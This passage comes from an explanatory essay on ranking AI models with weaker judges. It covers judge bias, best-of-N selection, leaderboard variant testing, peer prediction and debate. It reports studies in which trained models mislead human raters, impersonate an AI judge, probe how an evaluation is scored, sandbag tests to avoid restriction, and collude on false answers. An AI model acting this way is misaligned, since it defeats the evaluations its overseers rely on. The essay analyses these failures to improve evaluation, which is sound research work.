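Large contradictions were rare, but 0.09% of 200,000 positions is about 180. The rates for different checks aren't directly comparable. For board transformations, Fluri and colleagues used artificial positions and took the largest difference across seven versions of each. Most positions in the other checks came from a database of strong players' games. In one of those games, Leela recommended a rook move that allowed a forced checkmate, and its estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% to zero after that move.

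Using eight times as much search reduced the failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A program that searched for bad cases found up to nine times as many large contradictions as random sampling did. The rates in the table are therefore a poor guide to how often an opponent could find failures by looking for them.

These checks miss consistent errors. An engine that scored every position as even would pass all four, and Stockfish could misjudge a fortress the same way after White and Black swapped places. Playing out a long series of recommended moves would reveal more, because Stockfish's winning score eventually falls to zero even though White has made no mistake. Fluri and colleagues also found contradictions in Stockfish, but Stockfish's evaluations are on a different scale, so we can't tell from the results which engine is more consistent.

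The method also works where nobody knows the right answers. In the same study, GPT-4, a language model from 2023, estimated the chances of future events. In 10.9% of cases, its probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2. Prompting the model to consider both questions together reduced this to 2.9%. But as with KataGo, fixing one failure did not fix related ones, and the failure rate on rephrased questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

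### Testing before relying on a ranking

The easiest first check is to compare each pair of agents' results with the Elo prediction and investigate large differences. With ten agents and 100 games per pair, each score has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. About two of the 45 pairs will differ from the Elo prediction by more than two standard errors through chance alone, so the tester should have the suspicious pairs play again. The agents should come from different developers and training methods, and near-copies should not count as separate opponents.

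Varied opponents reveal only the weaknesses that one of them happens to exploit. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it before Wang and colleagues found the loop problem. When a failure would be serious, it is worth training an opponent specifically to beat the agent. This requires a fixed copy of the agent and enough computing power to play a very large number of games. The trained opponent should also play some weak players. If it beats the agent but loses to them, it has probably found a specific flaw. If it beats them easily, it may just be a stronger player than the agent.

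After each repair, the tester should train a new attacker, because defeating the old one shows only that the repair works against the old attack. The tester should report the attacker's training budget and the agent's search settings along with the win rate, since KataGo's results at 512 and 4,096 visits would look contradictory without them.

A weak judge can run logical checks without an opponent, as long as someone can state what must stay the same. These checks work best when a program searches for the worst contradictions and the tester follows the agent's recommendations for many steps.

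It makes sense to report weaknesses alongside the rating rather than subtract points for them, since their importance depends on how people use the agent. A Go player who studies ordinary games with KataGo may never encounter the loop problem, but someone who bets on it against strangers could lose every game.

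## Ranking AI models with a weaker model as judge

AI models mostly produce answers rather than game results, so ranking them means assessing those answers. Experts are slow and expensive, so many testers now use another AI model as the judge. The judge is often weaker than the newest models it assesses, because only existing models can judge a new one.

Testers can have the judge mark each answer as right or wrong, or show it two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They can also have weaker models write problems for the stronger ones and let a computer check the solutions.

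### Five benchmarks with known answers

Remeli and Hardt compared direct grading with pairwise comparison on five benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. They removed the options from multiple-choice questions, collected free-form answers from 10 to 27 models per benchmark, and had AI judges assess these answers without seeing the correct ones. They then checked the resulting rankings against the models' true accuracy.

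For direct grading, the judge labels an answer correct, incorrect or not attempted, and has to guess if it doesn't know. For a comparison, the judge reads two answers, either of which may be wrong, and picks the one it is more confident is correct. A program then finds the Bradley–Terry scores that best fit all the choices. If two models have scores θ₁ and θ₂, the probability that the judge picks the first model's answer is

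1 / (1 + e^(θ₂ − θ₁))

This is the Elo formula on a different scale, and one unit corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

The main judge was gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The table shows the share of model pairs that each method put in the wrong order.

| Benchmark | Subject | Questions | Models | Wrong order by comparison | Wrong order by direct grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many fields | 492 | 12 | 6.1% | 4.5% |
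| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 126 | 10 | 8.9% | 6.7% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 1,318 | 27 | 7.4% | 4.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Reasoning puzzles | 4,583 | 13 | 7.7% | 5.1% |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 500 | 11 | 20.0% | 38.2% |

On the four benchmarks other than SimpleQA, the Spearman correlation between the comparison ranking and the accuracy ranking was above 0.9. The judge was in the top half of the models on those benchmarks, so it was not especially weak. Direct grading reversed the accuracy order of slightly fewer pairs of models than comparison did, often only one or two fewer. On SimpleQA, the judge was the least accurate model, at 4.9%, and comparison did much better than direct grading. This result is based on 55 pairs of models, of which comparison reversed 11 and direct grading reversed 21.

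Results on SimpleQA varied widely among the other judges. The table gives Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and averages 0 for random ones.

| Judge | Developer | Judge's own accuracy | Tau by comparison | Tau by direct grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4 | Microsoft | 4.5% | 0.16 | −0.48 |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 4.9% | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 8.8% | 0.71 | 0.66 |
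| gemma-3-27b-it | Google | 9.6% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 59.3% | 0.82 | 0.96 |

Remeli and Hardt conclude that comparison is the safer method when the judge may be weak, since it beat direct grading for three of the four weak judges. But the tau of a random ordering of 11 models has a standard deviation of about 0.23, so the comparison rankings from phi-4 and gemma-3-27b-it are hard to distinguish from chance. Two of the four weak judges produced a useful ranking by comparison, but a tester without the correct answers would have had no obvious way of knowing which two.

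The exception, gemma-3-27b-it, ranked the models fairly well by direct grading because it marked answers from the less accurate models as incorrect more often. It did so for 7.6% to 21.6% of the answers from each of the three least accurate models, compared with 1.2% to 2.2% for the three most accurate. But its grades greatly overstated every model's accuracy. It marked 91.3% of all attempted answers as correct, although even the best model was right on only 53.8% of the questions it attempted. Comparing the models with each other wouldn't correct this, since comparisons don't show when every model is bad.

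They also made the ranking task easier by removing models until those left were at least one percentage point apart in accuracy. This step removed 13% to 29% of the models, depending on the benchmark. When they repeated the GSM8K test with 41 models instead of 27, tau for comparison fell only from 0.85 to 0.82. However, the extra models added 469 pairs, most of them more than a point apart, so the small drop is weak evidence of how well the judge separated models with similar accuracy.

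### How a judge can rank answers it could not give

A simple model shows why comparison can work with a poor judge. Suppose model A answers a share *a* of questions correctly and model B a share *b*, independently of each other. When exactly one of them is right, the judge picks the right answer with probability *r*. When both are right or both are wrong, it picks at random. Then

A's share of wins = 1/2 + (*a* − *b*) × (*r* − 1/2)

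The better model wins more often whenever *r* is above one half. As with the independent-error formula for chess engines, a weak judge shrinks the measured gap between the models without changing their order. If A is right 60% of the time, B is right 50% of the time and *r* is 0.6, A wins 51% of comparisons. The tester needs about 10,000 comparisons for A's lead over 50% to equal two standard errors, but only about 625 if *r* is 0.9.

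The judge may not pick at random when the answers are equally correct, which happens in half the comparisons in this example. If it favors B's style and picks B's answer in 53% of those cases, A's overall share falls by 1.5 percentage points to 49.5%, putting B ahead. With *r* at 0.9, the same bias would still leave A ahead with 52.5%. A small bias can therefore reverse a weak judge's ranking much more easily, and adding more comparisons doesn't correct this.

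In Remeli and Hardt's data, nearly 60% of comparisons were between two correct answers or two incorrect ones. The judge's rankings from these comparisons alone still had an average tau of 0.68, against 0.80 for all comparisons. Its choices must have depended on something other than correctness that correlated with the models' accuracy.

Part of the explanation is what Remeli and Hardt call echo, where a model keeps writing after its final answer, repeating a phrase or inventing and answering further questions. On BIG-Bench Hard, 65% of answers had echo, with rates ranging from 0% for GPT-4o to 97.8% for a very small Qwen model. To test whether echo affected the judge's choices, they took 500 pairs of answers without it and added repeated text to the end of one answer in each pair. The judge, o3, had originally picked answer A 65% of the time. It picked A 29% of the time when A had the repeated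 text and 81% when B had it. The effect largely disappeared when only one answer was correct, although that test had just 108 pairs.

So the ranking partly measured which models stopped when they should have. It still tracked accuracy because less accurate models echoed more. A developer who fixed the echoing would raise a model's score without making its answers more accurate, and the judge would need some other cue to separate models that don't echo. Correcting for answer length, formatting and the judge's preference for models from its own developer changed the rankings only slightly.

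### Two grades or three

Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, worked out when a judge's grades are enough to recover the true ranking without any correct answers to check them against. For right-or-wrong grading, suppose the judge passes a share *t* of correct answers and a share *f* of wrong ones. A model with true accuracy *a* then gets

share marked correct = *f* + *a* × (*t* − *f*)

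If the judge passes correct answers at a higher rate (*t*) than wrong ones (*f*), and both rates are the same for every model, more accurate models will get higher marks given enough questions. Even a very poor judge can therefore rank the models correctly. But the models' accuracies can't be worked out from the marks alone. If two models get marks of 60% and 50%, those are their true accuracies if the judge is perfect, but their true accuracies are about 67% and 33% if the judge passes 70% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones.

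With three or more grades, even the order can be impossible to determine. Suppose the judge can also call an answer partly right, and a wrong answer scores 0 points, a partly right answer 1, and a right answer 2.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's grades: wrong, partly right, right | 40%, 10%, 50% | 20%, 60%, 20% |
| True average if the judge makes no mistakes | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| True average if the judge marks a quarter of partly right answers as wrong | 1.13 | 1.20 |

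Both explanations fit the grades exactly, but A is better under one and B under the other. Even an unlimited number of questions would not show which is better. The tester also needs outside knowledge of how harshly the judge grades partly right answers. phi-4 failed in this way as a judge on SimpleQA. It had three labels to choose from, and it labelled as incorrect 76.7% of the responses in which a model declined to answer. The accuracy ranking was meant to exclude those responses, so counting them as wrong placed models that admitted ignorance, notably Anthropic's Claude models, much too low.

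Vossler and colleagues handle the uncertainty by stating their assumptions about the judge as probabilities and checking how much the ranking changes when those assumptions vary. They tested this on 19 models with two relatively weak judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. On GPQA, averaging the two judges' grades gave a rank correlation of 0.72 with the true ranking, and their method raised it to 0.82. On MMLU-Pro, their method made no real difference (0.83 and 0.82).

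Their results also show that standard error bars can be much too narrow. On a set of olympiad mathematics problems with three grades, the usual 95% intervals, which allow only for luck in the choice of questions, contained a model's true rank 54% of the time. Allowing for large differences in how the judge treats different models widened the intervals and raised this to 90%.

### When the judge and the model make the same mistakes

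All this depends on the judge treating every model's answers alike, and judges generally don't. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models make the same mistakes and whether that affects their grades. They could not simply count agreements, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions by chance. Their measure of similarity therefore subtracts chance:

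similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The similarity score is 0 if two models agree only as often as their accuracies imply and 1 if they always agree. It also uses the probability each model gives to each option, so two models that make different mistakes don't count as similar.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-form answers from 39 models to MMLU-Pro questions as right or wrong. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. Some of the higher marks were deserved, since accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. But after controlling for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. With Qwen2.5-72B as judge, the bias reversed the order of two models. Its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B scored 71% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 67%, although their accuracies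 on the multiple-choice version were 41% and 51%.

Excluding models from the judge's own family would have prevented that mistake, but Goel and colleagues found that judges also favour similar models from other developers. Remeli and Hardt corrected only for shared family, so their finding that self-preference hardly matters doesn't cover this bias. The evidence for the bias is a correlation, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without changing its abilities.

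Using several judges from different companies helps less if they make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so it's unclear whether the trend has continued.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a weaker judge can completely reverse the ranking of the models it grades. Suppose a judge answers 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. Models A and B answer those same questions correctly and some others too, for totals of 90% and 80%. When their answers are marked against the judge's, A scores 80%, because it disagrees with the judge on the 20% of questions where it is right and the judge is wrong. B scores 90%, and a copy of the judge would score 100%. Riis expected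 the same reversal if Crafty graded stronger engines.

Real models don't improve so neatly, but Dorner and colleagues found a milder version of the same effect. They graded the ten best models on the exam benchmark MMLU, as of July 2024, against the answers of Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate on it. The resulting ranking was very different from the true one. Much of the difference between this result and Remeli and Hardt's is probably because their models varied widely in accuracy, while these ten were close together.

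A judge can agree with experts on most answers and still rank two models in the wrong order. If it agrees with experts on 85% of each model's answers, its errors could raise one model's score by 15 points and lower the other's by 15. The ranking is therefore guaranteed to be correct only if the models' true scores are more than 30 points apart.

### How many expert labels a judge can replace

A tester can correct a judge's bias by having experts also mark a small sample of each model's answers. Suppose the judge marks 10,000 of a model's answers and passes 80%. The judge and the experts then both mark another 200, and the judge passes 82% while the experts find 75% correct. The judge's pass rate on that sample was 7 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the model is 73%. If the tester does this separately for every model, the judge's bias no longer distorts the ranking.

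The correction is only as precise as the expert sample, however many answers the judge marks. Dorner and colleagues showed that the best possible saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's marks and the experts' marks on individual answers. With unlimited marks from the judge, the expert labels go further by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

They then proved that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge agrees with the experts no more often than the model answers correctly. The judge can then at most halve the number of expert labels needed, so a job that needed 1,000 still needs at least 500.

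The limit arises because the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model it is judging. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and the judge rejects all its wrong answers but also an equal number of right ones. The judge agrees with the experts on 90% of answers, but half of its rejections are wrong. ρ² is 0.44 and the factor is 1.8, so the tester still needs about 560 labels instead of 1,000. If the judge made only half as many mistakes as the model, the limit would rise to 4.

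In the MMLU experiments with right-or-wrong marks, the factor stayed below 2 except when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. The limit doesn't apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. For example, a judge that can run a program against tests may make far fewer mistakes than the model that wrote the program.

### Near-equal agents

The tester's hardest decision is usually between two good candidates. Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) studied this choice in *GAUGE*, using customer-service agents. An AI model playing a customer talked to each agent about a task such as changing an order, and AI judges read the transcript and scored the service from 1 to 7. To determine which tasks had succeeded, the researchers relied mainly on software that checked whether the shop's or airline's database ended up in the correct state. They tested 25 agents based on 14 models,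 most of them at two settings.

Four judges from Anthropic and OpenAI all ranked the 25 agents well, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.94 with the true success rates. Among the 11 best agents, the correlations fell to between 0.25 and 0.51. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 put the wrong agent ahead in 0.9% of pairs whose success rates differed by at least 10 points, and in 31% of closer pairs.

These judges were about as capable as the agents. When Bodhwani and colleagues tested three of the judges on the same tasks, the judges succeeded 77% to 84% of the time, compared with 87% for the best agent. The researchers argue that the top agents are too similar to separate. They reason that if weak judges were the problem, the strongest judges should have done better than the others, but they did not.

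Their data suggest this is only part of the explanation. Success rates among the top 11 ran from 66% to 87%, with standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so the best and worst of them did differ. Luck in the agents' results doesn't explain the judges' ranking errors either, because the judges scored the same conversations as the database check. A judge that recognized every success would have reproduced the measured order exactly, however close the agents were.

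The detailed rankings suggest a bias toward OpenAI's agents. Opus 4.8 reversed 18 of the 55 pairs among the top 11 agents, and in 13 of those 18 it put an OpenAI agent above one that had succeeded more often. It ranked the three OpenAI agents first, second and third, although they were third, seventh and ninth by success rate. Removing them raises its correlation with success rate from 0.48 to 0.81. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 put the same three agents on top in the same order. It also placed both DeepSeek agents above all the Claude agents, so removing OpenAI's agents raises its correlation much less, from 0.25 to 0.38. All these correlations are uncertain because there are so few agents. A measured correlation of 0.51 from 11 agents is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.85.

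The top models were probably so close that the judges' preferences decided their order. The judges were also told to consider quality of service and adherence to policy, so some disagreement with pure success rates was to be expected. When all four judges were averaged, the error rate for close pairs stayed at 31%. Declining to rank pairs whose scores were within the margin of error did help. This left between a third and a half of the close pairs, and the judge got 14.8% of those wrong.

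What a judge can see may matter more than how capable it is. Three people rated 150 of the conversations without knowing whether the task had succeeded. Of the 40 they found satisfactory, 23 had failed, the same failure rate as in the whole sample. An AI judge that saw only the conversation was no better at telling success from failure. The judges that could also see the agent's goal and its actions in the database did much better. Of the conversations they approved, 20% had failed, compared with 40% overall.

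### Letting weaker models set the problems

A weak model can write problems for a computer to mark instead of assessing answers itself. In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025), models take turns writing short programs and asking the others what each program will print. Running the program gives the correct answer, so a model can set a problem that it can't solve. The model setting the problem also writes nine wrong options, and solvers choose between the correct answer and three of these. Each solver tries the problem repeatedly with different wrong options until its success rate is clear. A check for near-duplicates stops models from repeating questions.

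Four weaker models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Haiku 3 and Claude Haiku 3.5) played 50 rounds. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 then answered these models' problems, and Sonnet 4 ranked clearly ahead. The order stayed much the same after the two Sonnets joined and also set problems.

Gould and colleagues say that weaker models can "reliably" separate stronger ones, but their evidence comes from only one pair of strong models, which a coin toss would order correctly half the time. Ordering five separate pairs correctly would be much better evidence, since that would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. Both Sonnets also came from the same company as two of the four problem-setters.

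The choice of setters can affect the ranking. When the researchers kept only problems that the setter could solve, models tended to do best on their own problems, so a strong model that resembled the setters might gain an advantage over an equally strong one that didn't. Single problems were also a poor guide to overall ability. On one problem, Gemini 2.0 Flash was always right and Sonnet 3.5 always wrong, although Sonnet 3.5 ranked higher overall.

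Machine marking removes the judge's errors, but it still can't rank two strong models if the setters can't think of a problem that either gets wrong. Both then get full marks, just as two chess players who beat every opponent get the same score. The models might also all overlook the same kind of problem. Predicting a program's output is trivial for models that can run code, so testers of current AI agents would need a different kind of problem. Gould and colleagues suggest formal proofs, which a computer can check even if the setter doesn't know how to find one.

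### Tasks timed by people

Another approach uses people to measure how hard the tasks are. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people as they complete tasks, then has models attempt the same tasks. As foxphilip explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, a model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which its chance of success falls to a chosen level, usually 50%. At the 50% level, a model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. The people only have to finish the tasks, so they don't need to understand the model's work or be better than the model.

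This gives a scale that has meaning outside the group of models being compared, which Elo ratings and pairwise comparisons lack. But it needs tasks that the best models often fail, and these are running out. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks used in the original measurements took people eight hours or less. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities models need for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

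A test whose longest tasks take eight hours can't reliably measure a horizon (the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time) well beyond eight hours. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of two-hour tasks and 80% of eight-hour tasks. If the tester fits the usual S-shaped curve, in which the odds of success fall by the same factor each time the task length doubles, the estimated horizon is about 86 hours. If the model had instead succeeded on 84% of the eight-hour tasks, which is two more successes out of 50, the estimate would be about 570 hours. The results show that the model's horizon is longer than eight hours but not how much longer, just as a perfect score against weak opponents doesn't show how much stronger a player is.

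Longer tasks solve the problem only for a while. Having three people each complete 50 forty-hour tasks would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in METR's original measurements, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. At that rate, the tasks would have to be eight times as long a year later, or eight working weeks each. METR has already begun to rely on estimates of how long some tasks would take. Its November update added tasks "estimated to take humans far longer" than the original ones, according to Newsroom America.

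The update also included tasks that computers can't score. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. People can still recognize these failures, so the tasks are useful for now. Once models produce designs that METR's staff find useful, the staff will have to decide which are better, and by then they may be weaker at the task than the models.

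## When the agent being judged can influence the judge

The world champions in Guid and Bratko's study were playing to beat their opponents and didn't know that Crafty would later grade their moves. Crafty's errors could favour one champion's style over another's, but no champion could take advantage of them.

An AI model's developer may have trained it on the judge's verdicts, the model may recognize that it is taking a test, and it often writes the explanation that the judge reads before deciding. METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that AI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation had tried to learn how it was scored. Remeli and Hardt got good rankings from weak judges, but the models they ranked had not been trained against those judges.

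### How selection finds the judge's errors

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly. A judge gives right answers 8 points and most wrong answers 4. But 1% of the model's answers are wrong but very convincing to the judge, and these get 10 points. These mistakes are rare enough that the judge would rank ordinary models well.

Now the developer has the model write *N* answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score. A convincing wrong answer wins if the model writes at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^*N*. A right answer wins with probability 0.99^*N* − 0.39^*N*.

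| Answers written per question | Chosen answer is right | Chosen answer is wrong but convincing | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1% | 6.5 |
| 4 | 94% | 4% | 8.0 |
| 10 | 90% | 10% | 8.2 |
| 100 | 37% | 63% | 9.3 |
| 300 | 5% | 95% | 9.9 |

Accuracy improves as the system picks from more answers, up to five, and then falls sharply, while the judge's score keeps rising. The judge would rank a system that picks from 100 answers far above one that writes a single answer, even though the first system is right much less often. Training on the judge's scores can have the same effect, because it makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common.

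Purely random errors do less damage. Suppose that answer quality and the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The top-scoring of 10 answers will score on average 22 points above the mean, and the top-scoring of 100 will score 35 points above it. Choosing from more answers still improves quality, but half of each lead is error, so the judge overstates the chosen answer's quality by 11 points in the first case and 18 in the second.

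Guid and Bratko could hope that Crafty's errors would average out over thousands of moves. Selecting answers by the judge's scores prevents this because it keeps answers the judge overrates and discards those it underrates.

### Training on human approval

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers then train the first model to get higher predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether this training makes models more accurate or only more convincing.

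The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For the question-answering model, they tried two training signals, one based on people's ratings of similar answers and the other on votes from general comparisons of chatbots. They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which. The readers had three minutes per answer and the students had ten.

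| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness improved little or not at all in the three cases, yet ranking the models by approval would have put the trained versions clearly ahead. When the training used ratings of similar answers, readers' verdicts on the trained model were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

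The trained question-answering model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its errors easy to spot. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied more on running tests. Its training had rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, and its faulty programs often passed the students' tests as well. In one comparison, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the original's passed 58.3%, but the students' tests were better at exposing the original's errors.

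The evaluators were not careless. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. A control run also suggests that the training signal was the cause. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

These models were small, and judges with more time might have found more of the errors. But a similar pattern has since appeared with AI judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model trained on an AI judge's verdicts kept earning higher rewards while its accuracy fell. It inserted comments that impersonated the judge, used authoritative language and declared that problems were flawed.

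### Submitting many variants and publishing one

Developers can also benefit from a judge's errors without training on its verdicts, by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website that computes Bradley–Terry scores from visitors' votes on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. The paper found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models.

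Identical variants get different scores by chance. With 3,000 votes against equal opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest score among 27 equally good variants will on average be about two standard errors too high, or roughly 13 points. With only 1,000 votes each, it will on average be about 22 points too high.

To test this on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena, which operates the site, correctly replied that the margins of error overlapped, but a developer who can choose which score to publish still benefits from chance differences like this one.

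The two sides disagreed more sharply about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports simulated gains of about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20. Arena objected that these numbers depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much variants differ. Arena's own simulation put the gain at about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points the calculation above would give. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the paper's simulation mixed lucky scores with real differences between variants, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

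Arena is right that fresh votes after a model's release remove the luck, but they don't remove a bias in what voters like. Meta entered a different version of Llama 4 from the one it released to the public. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clear that this was a customized model "to optimize for human preference". If voters favour a confident or friendly manner over accuracy, more votes will only confirm the model's high rank.

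Access to the site's data can help developers learn what voters want. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The gains on other tasks were limited. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on the site.

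Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, criticized the operators' first reply for ignoring the unpublished scores of withdrawn variants, which would help outsiders judge how far selection had raised the published score. As of April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still allowed developers to test several variants privately and withdraw them. It marked a released model's score as preliminary until the model had enough new votes. Several Cohere researchers co-wrote *The Leaderboard Illusion*, and Cohere's models compete on the site, but the paper's main complaint doesn't depend on its estimate of the effect's size.

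### Why a low score proves little

A model can also influence a ranking by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It might have reason to if a high score on a test of dangerous abilities would lead its developer to restrict it. Chess players can also lose deliberately, although they can't win just by deciding to.

Suppose that half of all models can do a certain kind of task. Capable models pass a test of it 90% of the time when they try, and the others pass 5% of the time. If every model tries, one that fails has about a 10% chance of being capable. If 30% of the capable models fail deliberately, that chance rises to 28%. A pass remains strong evidence of ability, because the chance that a passing model is capable falls only from 95% to 93%. So as long as a model can't cheat, it is safer to treat its score as a lower limit on its ability than as an estimate.

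Sandbagging is also hard to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A second team examined the models' answers, internal workings and response to further training, but could not reliably tell which ones were sandbagging.

Brief training did bring out the sandbagging models' full performance, even with a single correct demonstration. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an auditor who saw a score rise after training couldn't be sure whether the model had been hiding an ability or had just learned something. Testers can still use the higher score in a ranking either way. The researchers had built the sandbagging into these models, so the experiment doesn't show that the same training would work on a model that developed the behaviour in another way.

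### Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

Peer prediction is designed to reward honesty even when the judge can't tell which answers are right. It relies on the idea that people who know more can predict the answers of people who know less, but not the reverse.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen illustrate this with a puzzle in a presentation on the method, which other researchers had devised. A circle with a radius of 1 rolls around the outside of a circle with a radius of 3. How many times does it turn before it returns to its starting point? The obvious answer is 3, the ratio of the radii, but the correct answer is 4 because going around the large circle adds a turn. Someone who knows this can predict that most people will say 3, while someone who believes the answer is 3 has no reason to expect anyone to say 4. An outsider who can't solve the puzzle can therefore identify the better-informed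 person by comparing the two people's predictions of how others will answer.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted an existing version of the method to language models. Their system doesn't ask the models to predict one another. Instead, a separate model, the predictor, estimates how likely one model was to give its answer, first without seeing another model's answer and then after reading it. The model whose answer the predictor read earns

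score = log *P*(other model's answer, after reading) − log *P*(other model's answer, before reading)

If reading the answer raises the probability from 20% to 50%, the score is ln(2.5), or 0.92. If a misleading answer lowers it from 20% to 10%, the score is −0.69. The system repeats this for every pair of models and adds up the scores, without the predictor having to determine who is right.

Qiu and colleagues show that if all the models and the predictor start with the same beliefs about how answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning no model can expect to gain by being the only one to lie. No other equilibrium gives any of them a higher reward. They prove approximately the same result for differing beliefs, provided there are enough models and predictors drawn from the same varied population.

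In the experiments, AI judges that graded answers directly did worse than guessing at telling honest models from deceptive ones when the models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times larger than the predictor. Qiu and colleagues also trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) to give deceptive answers, then retrained it on peer prediction scores from a predictor with only 135 million parameters. This restored most of the accuracy it had lost. Retraining on the verdicts of an ordinary judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

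The proposed explanation is that a strong predictor can work out much of the answer alone, so what it reads makes little difference. A weak predictor depends more on what it reads, so honest answers help it more and deceptive ones hurt it more.

This also means the method can fail when the predictor is too strong. In one test, the correlation between peer prediction scores and correctness was 0.19 with a predictor of half a billion parameters but −0.16 with one of 7 billion. For an ordinary judge, the correlation rose from −0.02 to 0.24 over the same range of sizes. Results also vary by subject. When Qiu and colleagues compared average scores with average accuracy, the correlation was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. They suggest choosing the predictor by testing several on questions with known answers, but one that works on those may not work on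 harder questions.

Collusion is a more basic problem, because the theorems cover only a model that lies alone. If two models give the same false answer, each makes the other easier to predict. With four models and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, Qiu and colleagues found that a single deceptive model scored worse than the honest ones, but deception became advantageous once two of the four were deceptive. Deception was less effective against a smaller predictor, although results were mixed when three of the four models were deceptive. Models trained on similar data could also agree on false answers without colluding.

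The presentation raises another difficulty, which matters most for the strongest models. If a model knows something no other model knows, revealing it won't help the predictor guess the others' answers, so the model has no incentive to reveal it. Qiu and colleagues propose using a large and varied group, so that a model can't be sure it is the only one that knows. They describe this as a heuristic, not a robust solution. A model far ahead of every other participant could still reasonably conclude that some of its knowledge is unique.

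### Debate before a weak judge

Debate gives the judge help from a second strong model. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person decides between them. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one, so the honest side could point out errors the judge would have missed. Each debater faces only one opponent, unlike the honest adviser in Deception Chess, who faced two liars.

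*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine sets of questions, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters and weaker models as most of the judges. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser, but the comparison favored debate because the researchers had assigned the adviser to defend the wrong answer half the time.

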